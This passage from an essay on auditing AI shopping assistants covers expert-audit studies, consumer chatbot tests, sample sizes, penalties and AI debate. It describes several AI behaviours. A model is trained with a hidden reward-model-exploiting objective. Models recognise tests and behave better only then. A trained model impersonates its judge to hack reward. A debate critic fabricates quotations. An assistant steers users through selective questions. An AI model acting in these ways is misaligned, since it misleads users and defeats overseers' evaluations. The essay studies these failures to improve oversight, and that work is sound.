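| Permission to spend up to €200 | €87 |

The first three averages do not differ significantly. The wrong guess raised the average bill to €67, even excluding a €450 outlier. Shops claimed unneeded repairs or services in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% in the other three groups. Extra work does not seem to explain the higher bills, because 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the job.

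Kerschbamer and colleagues treat the usual diagnosis fee, €36 on average, as a fair price for the whole job. By that rough standard, about 40% of shops overcharged even when the email included no extra information.

A customer who asks an assistant about the beeps and passes on its guess is in the same position as these owners. The guess saves nothing even if it is correct, and a wrong one is expensive, so even an honest assistant can cost its user money by making a diagnosis it cannot check.

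For the dental study *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray. He had a superficial enamel lesion in one tooth, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, and between them they proposed to fill 13 different teeth.

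The patient sometimes dressed as a wealthier man and sometimes mentioned he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for another opinion.

| Patient's appearance | Fillings recommended, no mention of a second opinion | Fillings recommended, second opinion mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Less wealthy | 38% | 27% |
| Wealthier | 20% | 27% |

Mentioning the second opinion made no significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with audits of Chinese hospitals, where students described flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of the students, but to only 39% of those who showed they knew antibiotics were inappropriate. That knowledge applies to every patient with a cold, but whether a tooth needs a filling depends on the tooth. Shoppers may likewise gain more from knowing how often washing machines fail than from a vague suspicion about one repair quote.

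The dentists who recommended fillings also had more free time, and could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. This suggests that some recommended treatment because they needed the work. But between them they recommended filling 13 different teeth, which suggests that some were also making mistakes. An audit measures how often advice is wrong without establishing why, so it suits AI assistants, which can give bad advice without any motive.

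Financial advisers can profit by leaving a client's own mistake uncorrected, without having to invent a problem as a dishonest dentist or repairer must. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to advisers. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, while others held the stock of one company or a diversified mix of cheap index funds. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to those who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

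### What customer ratings revealed about hidden overcharging

The laptop study also contains evidence that ratings can partly reflect harms customers do not see. In a second round, undercover customers took the same fault to the 58 Berlin repair shops with at least three online reviews. Shops rated below the median charged an average of €60, compared with €43 for shops rated above it.

Most customers could not have known that the repair took only a moment. Their star ratings depended largely on whether the staff were friendly and whether the repair worked. Shops that did well on these points apparently also tended to charge less, so even uninformed ratings might give training a weak, indirect signal against overcharging.

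The link between good ratings and lower prices may not hold when someone tries to earn good ratings. Yelp's software separates reviews it considers reliable from the rest, which may include fakes. Positive reviews were associated with lower prices among the reliable ones and with higher prices among the others. Training pushes an assistant toward higher ratings much harder than the market pushes a Berlin repair shop, and an assistant can become friendlier without recommending cheaper repairs.

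### Consumer organizations test chatbots

Consumer organizations are well placed to audit assistants because their own product tests provide the right answers. A Consumer Reports writer found that Gemini misreported the magazine's reliability score for the Lexus GX as a perfect 100, when the actual score was 46.

In September 2025, the British organization Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools and had its experts score the answers. The experts had planted a mistake in one question, which asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules.

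Another question was about checking a tax code and claiming a refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to refund companies, which are known for high fees, alongside the free government service. A user who chose one of these companies and received a refund might be pleased with the advice and never realize they could have claimed it for free.

Which? ran a smaller test in 2026, with 15 questions about personal finance and the free versions of five tools.

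| Tool | Score in 2025 (40 questions) | Score in 2026 (15 money questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | – |

The questions and scoring criteria changed, so the lower scores in 2026 do not show that the tools got worse. The scores also mix accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so a score of 60 does not mean that 40% of answers were wrong.

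When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named an account that did not exist, Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three chatbots could not identify the best ones. When asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often below market price. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI got different results in its own test with search turned on.

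Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi tested chatbots with shopping questions covering about 151 brands. Perplexity showed fake or otherwise risky shops in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Buyers will notice if a fake shop sends them nothing, but they may not notice if it sends a good imitation.

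A test without a known answer reveals less. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the startup Product.ai asked four assistants 220 shopping questions, five times each, and found repeatable factual conflicts on 86% of the questions. When two assistants give different prices, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which. If all four give the same outdated price, this method misses the error.

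Chatbots' answers also change from day to day, so a single day's test could miss faults. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions daily for ten weeks and compared the replies with prepared answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many replies were accurate, but some presented old information as current, and a few chatbots gave inconsistent answers.

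These tests find errors, but most cannot identify a cause because they do not change one factor at a time. The sponsored-flight tests did this by varying the customer's wealth. An auditor could similarly ask about the washing-machine warranty twice, once for a machine that fails 2% of the time and once for one that fails 78% of the time, with both failure rates available to the assistant. The assistant should advise against the first warranty and recommend the second. An assistant that rejects every warranty would get the second case wrong, even if it sounded prudent.

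Auditors can also test assistants in ways that would be unethical with human experts. Gottschalk and colleagues could not test for undertreatment, because their patient would have had to go without necessary care. An auditor can invent a user with a dangerous brake fault, and nobody is harmed if the assistant gives bad advice.

### How many trials an audit needs

Suppose an assistant steers users to a bad deal in 2% of its answers. The chance of seeing this at least once in n independent trials is

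1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 95% with 150 trials, 55% with 40 questions, as in the first Which? test, and 26% with 15. So a small test that finds no steering provides little reassurance.

Comparing two versions of an assistant usually takes more trials. Suppose one recommends the sponsor 50% of the time and the other 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the usual formula for the number of trials per version is

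n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

In the dental study, dentists recommended fillings in 38% of visits by the less wealthy-looking patient when he didn't mention a second opinion, and in 27% when he did. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 274 visits per group. The researchers had 45, so their result leaves open whether mentioning a second opinion helped him.

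An auditor can ask an assistant the same question 385 times in an afternoon, but this measures its advice about only one flight or one dishwasher. To find out whether it steers shoppers in general, the auditor needs to ask repeatedly about a wide range of products.

### Looking for a bias inside the model

Auditors who ask questions have to guess where the bias lies. With access to the model itself, they may find a bias they had not thought to test. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give answers that reward models supposedly overrate, whether or not users would want them. Its training data included invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

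Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. One useful tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. An auditor could see which patterns were active when the model added chocolate, then look for other text that activated them. Some of that text was about the biases of reward models.

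This is encouraging for detecting unseen harm, because the hidden objective was to score well on a flawed reward model. But the researchers had planted it through documents that described it, which made it easier to find. A tendency to recommend expensive dishwashers could emerge from thousands of ratings without any document describing it. Outside auditors would also need the company's permission to examine the model, and would still need market prices to tell whether its advice was bad.

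### When a model recognizes the test

Undercover audits work because the expert suspects nothing. The Zurich dentists thought they had an ordinary patient. An assistant may detect that a request is artificial, for example because it contains exactly two flights and a neatly described customer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

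If an assistant gives good advice whenever it recognizes a test, the audit measures

observed steering rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

An assistant that steers 60% of real users, but recognizes half the tests and doesn't steer in those, will appear to steer 30%. Running more trials makes the 30% estimate more precise but no closer to 60%. At the same recognition rate, a fault that affects 2% of real answers would appear in only 1% of tests, so an auditor would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

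Auditors can make a test harder for a model to recognize by basing cases on real conversations, with permission, and by using the consumer app instead of a developer connection. Which? put its first 40 questions to the tools through an ordinary browser. Auditors can also check whether advice changes when they make the same case look more or less like a test.

### Turning findings into training and penalties

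Some findings already reach developers. In response to the first Which? test, Google said it uses examples of errors in AI Overviews to improve its systems. A developer could go further and build audit cases into training.

In the warranty example, the pleasing pitch gives the bad advice a reward advantage worth £4. Suppose the developer checks a share q of training answers against the right answer and subtracts a penalty P from the reward whenever the assistant recommends the bad warranty. The bad advice loses its advantage if

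q × P > £4

The penalty has to exceed £4,000 if the developer checks one answer in 1,000, but only £40 if it checks one in ten. The developer can choose a high rate because it can generate the cases itself. The method fails if the assistant can distinguish the checked cases from the others, because training then makes it careful only on the checked cases.

The developer also needs to keep some cases out of training, because improvement on the training cases may not carry over to others, as Kutasov and colleagues found. An assistant might learn the right answer for 1,000 audited washing machines and still give bad advice about dishwashers.

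The same arithmetic applies to penalties for the operator. If an operator gains £30 from each bad sale and a regulator checks one sale in 1,000, the penalty for each bad sale caught has to exceed £30,000 to outweigh the gain. If the regulator recognizes only half the bad sales it checks, the penalty has to exceed £60,000.

Courts would be reluctant to fine a company £30,000 over one vacuum cleaner. But an assistant advises millions of people, and a regulator can use a sample to estimate how it treats all of them. Suppose the assistant makes a million sales, and the regulator checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 were bad. The true share of bad sales is then probably between 57% and 63%, and the operator has gained about £18 million. A single fine above that amount has the same effect as a £30,000 fine for each of the 600 cases, and is much easier to justify.

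Customers have less recourse. According to the 2026 Which? report, people cannot yet get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, though a review commissioned by the UK's financial regulator considered whether they could. Even if they could, compensation for an overpriced warranty would depend on someone else discovering the loss, perhaps through an audit.

### Which audits the law requires

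Full Fact notes that the head of Microsoft AI has described broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so it is too early to tell whether the standards will cover consumer advice.

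The state laws address other dangers. The Illinois law resembles California's, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad warranty advice that cost 20 million people $57 each would add up to more than $1 billion, but not in a single incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. But it covers manipulation on a scale that threatens society, which is unlikely to include advice that leads people to overpay slightly for a dishwasher.

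Ordinary consumer law applies to steering. In the UK, the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information. For a large operator, that could easily exceed the £18 million in the example above. But the regulator first needs evidence, and the law does not require operators to audit their assistants' shopping advice.

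## Debate and rival advisers

An audit works only when somebody already knows the right answer. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training AI on questions that people cannot judge unaided. The developer does not need to know the missing fact, because one of the systems earns its reward by finding it.

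### A debate over a vacuum cleaner

Suppose an assistant recommends a $180 vacuum cleaner. A second system, the critic, looks for the worst flaw in the advice and finds the same machine for $120 at another shop. The assistant replies that the cheaper one is refurbished. The critic quotes the line on the shop's page that describes it as new. If the assistant has no answer, the judge decides for the critic. The judge only has to read one line on a page and compare two prices, which requires no knowledge of vacuum cleaners or what they usually cost.

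In the original proposal, each system first states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner in what is a zero-sum game. A system loses if it leaves a single flaw unanswered, even if everything else it said was right, so a debate can follow one line of argument and stay short.

If the critic has only one turn, the assistant can win when

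∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃x means "there is an answer x", ∀y means "for every objection y", and H is 1 if the judge accepts the answer after hearing the objection. The $180 machine fails this test because one good objection exists. Longer debates add alternating turns. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple statements could settle very hard questions, such as which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Real debaters are imperfect, so the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

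A debate rewards the critic for mentioning the $120 offer, whereas ordinary ratings reward nobody for it. The critic has the same incentive to reveal a hidden commission, provided it can see the commission. In the sponsored-flight tests, the sponsorship appeared only in the website's instructions, so a critic would need access to those instructions and a way to prove to the judge what they contained.

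### From verdict to reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn an AI judge's verdicts into rewards. The judge votes eight times on each answer. The assistant's reward is the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six votes favor the answer, the assistant receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critique that reduces the six votes to two raises the critic's reward to 0.75, so the assistant learns to give advice that holds up against such critiques. After training, the assistant can answer users without a debate.

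In the warranty example, a critic informs an uninformed judge by proving the 2% failure rate. The good advice wins most comparisons once about 10% of judges are informed, so the critic would not need to succeed very often.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Software marked whether each quotation in the arguments came from the story.

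| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. That is a bad sign for ordinary RLHF, which trains one adviser to win approval with nobody arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

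Confident verdicts were the most reliable. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. A developer could likewise train only on the confident verdicts.

Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, the debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story. Irving and colleagues' first experiment had a similar safeguard. An image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole digit chose the pixels, the right digit won 89% of the time, although the classifier then had only two digits to choose between. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. Debaters could use a price on a shop's page as this kind of evidence, but not the condition of a strut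 that the garage has thrown away.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. Compared with no help, debate worked best when the debaters had an article the judge could not see, but judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where everyone saw the same material, debate brought little or no improvement. A developer who can show the rater a price list should therefore do that before setting up a debate about prices.

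The 2024 experiment also included advisers that argued for the answer they believed, which is closer to an assistant that recommends an overpriced machine by mistake. An adviser arguing alone convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

### What later experiments changed

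Debate also outperformed a single adviser in experiments with people in 2025 and 2026, though by a smaller margin. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. Unlike the debaters in the story experiment, these had no text hidden from the judge and no tool to verify quotations. An accuracy of 58% is only a little better than a coin toss, and a shopper whose assistant cites no checkable prices may do no better.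 Groups of judges did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65% when their votes were weighted by confidence.

AI judges, which a developer would need to assess millions of answers, gave mixed results. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90%. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues cite a possible explanation from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026): debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

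These experiments tested debate without training on the verdicts. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues did train on them, using mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the model being trained. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when software checked the final answers. The critic was more useful later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak. Without one, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This stability matters because a developer who cannot measure accuracy, as with most consumer advice, would not know when to stop training.

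The critic had to be trained alongside the model. In early trials, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, so asking a second model to review each answer may not be enough. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as ordinary RLHF does, made reward hacking start sooner.

The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, a critic facing a weakened judge invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for objecting. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the developer restricts the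 players.

In the warranty example, suppose that a false argument convinces the judge in 30% of debates that 78% of the machines fail. The judge then picks the bad advice 95% of the time. To compensate, honest arguments would have to establish the true failure rate in about 35% of debates, instead of 10%.

None of these debates was about what to buy. Kenton and colleagues say it remains open whether the benefits of debate extend to questions without a checkable answer. Some shopping questions have one, such as which of two shops charges less for the same vacuum cleaner, but whether a quieter machine is worth another $60 depends on the user.

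### When competing interests bring out the truth

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model can be vague but cannot lie. As *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains, each party names a set of possibilities that must include the truth.

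Suppose 2% of washing machines fail. A warranty seller is allowed to say that the rate is between 2% and 50%, but not that it is 40%. A skeptical buyer assumes the rate is 2%, because a seller with a higher figure would have given it. This buyer doesn't need a rival adviser. A naive buyer might take the middle of the range, 26%. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed buyer, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition for full disclosure as requiring that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

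| Condition | Two AI debaters | Two competing shopping assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Some party wants each fact known | Yes, if only one can win | Not if both profit from hiding it |
| The parties know the facts | Only facts they can find or receive | The same |
| The parties cannot lie | Only if the judge can check their evidence | Only if the user can check it |

Debate meets the first condition by design, but whether it meets the others depends on the purchase. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies advisers who face a penalty for lying. If the penalty is large enough to deter all lies, the buyer can always make the right choice, but for much real information the penalty is smaller. In training, a debater is penalized for a lie only if someone catches it, so a developer could subtract reward for every quotation that fails a check.

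Competition between assistants from different companies might also help. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's aims. Their main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' aims comes close to the user's:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u

U₁ and U₂ are how much each system values an outcome, and u is how much the user values it. The weights w cannot be negative, and c is a constant. In the paper's example, every drug company sponsors a medical AI that favors its own drugs. The biases cancel out when averaged, and under further assumptions, competition leaves the doctor about as well off as one perfectly aligned system would.

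The biases of shopping assistants may not cancel. Suppose two assistants value the user's money as much as their own, and each earns $25 when its own brand of dishwasher sells. Averaged across the two assistants, each brand gets a bonus of $12.50, so neither has an advantage over the other. But buying either machine still has a $12.50 advantage over repairing the old one with a $10 part. Adding a third assistant that earned $25 from repairs would remove that advantage.

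Collina and colleagues also consider a user who evaluates all the assistants and then keeps the best one. This user has to measure how good each assistant's advice is, which a buyer of repairs or warranties cannot do.

### Second opinions

A driver who doubts a repair quote can ask another garage. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, found that customers who seek several opinions can keep experts honest when searching and diagnosis are cheap. When searching and diagnosis are expensive, reputation is more likely to do this. Suppose a garage quotes $400 for a new strut, but tightening a loose bolt for $40 might fix the problem, and a second diagnosis costs $50. The second opinion pays for itself on average if it has more than about a 14% chance of saving the driver $360.

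An AI assistant can give another opinion almost for free, but it cannot inspect the car. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) shows that when customers cannot observe how carefully experts diagnose a problem, price competition conflicts with the experts' incentive to make an effort. An assistant that competes on price might similarly save money by searching fewer shops, which would make its advice less careful.

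More advisers do not always produce more research. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) cites a model in which a client may prefer one biased expert to several, because several experts would each rely on the others to gather information. Better diagnosis does not guarantee better advice either. Baumann and Rasch (2023) find that more dishonest recommendations for major treatments can offset an improvement in diagnosing minor problems. In the dental audit, mentioning a second opinion made no significant difference.

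A second assistant trained on ratings has the same incentives as the first. If misinformed raters like reassuring advice to buy the warranty, both assistants will tend to give it, and the user learns little from their agreement. A debate critic is rewarded for disagreeing, but this also gives it a reason to object to good advice.

### When both systems miss the same fact

Debaters often have more in common than their incentives. In the 2026 training experiment, for example, one model played both roles. Suppose the assistant overlooks the $120 vacuum cleaner 30% of the time. If the critic overlooks it equally often but independently, the critic finds the offer in 70% of the debates where the assistant missed it. If both run the same search and read the same pages, the critic may never find it in those debates.

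Using models from different companies would help only where their errors differ. All the models in the skincare experiment preferred the known brand, so a critic from another company might prefer it too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that a debater that shares the brand preference may also argue less convincingly for the cheaper cream. Giving the critic its own price database may help more than changing the model. An AI grader with search could also look up the price, but a critic has a reason to keep looking for a flaw.

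Both systems can also lack facts about the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. If it asks a vacuum buyer about suction but never about noise, an honest critic that sees only the conversation will have no information about the user's sleeping baby. The critic would need to be able to ask the user its own questions.

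### Debating a sample of answers

Human judges are too expensive for most small purchases. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges spent more than a thousand hours making 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes on each. At $20 an hour, each judgment would cost about $3, which might be worth paying to save $60 on a vacuum cleaner but not to save $1 on a cable.

AI judges are cheaper, and a developer can spread the cost of training over all later users. Suppose a debate adds a critique, a reply and eight votes to an answer, and each of these ten steps costs as much as the answer. Debating every answer would make this part of training 11 times as expensive, while debating one in 100 would add 10%.

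Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some debates. This saves human time, but the systems still have to debate. A reward model that scored answers without a debate would need the facts the critic had found, just as it needs the facts given to informed raters.

The developer could instead debate a random share q of answers and subtract a penalty P whenever the judge rejects one. Suppose the judge is right with probability a, whether the advice is good or bad. To overcome the £4 advantage that the pleasing pitch gives the bad warranty advice, the developer needs

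q × P × (2a − 1) > £4

If the developer debates one answer in ten, the penalty must exceed £53 when the judge is right 88% of the time, and £250 when the judge is right 58% of the time. If the judge does no better than chance, no penalty is large enough. An audit, where the right answer is known, needs a penalty of only £40. But debate lets the developer choose which answers to check after the assistant has written them, so the assistant has no prepared test case to recognize.

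A critic with too small a search budget may also be worthless. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) models two parties with limited budgets for sending reports to someone estimating a changing situation. In one example, the second party brings no benefit until its budget matches the first's, after which the receiver's payoff can rise from 0.30 toward 0.38 as the second party's budget grows. The model is not about shopping, but it suggests debating fewer answers with a critic that can search properly, rather than attaching a quick critique to every answer.
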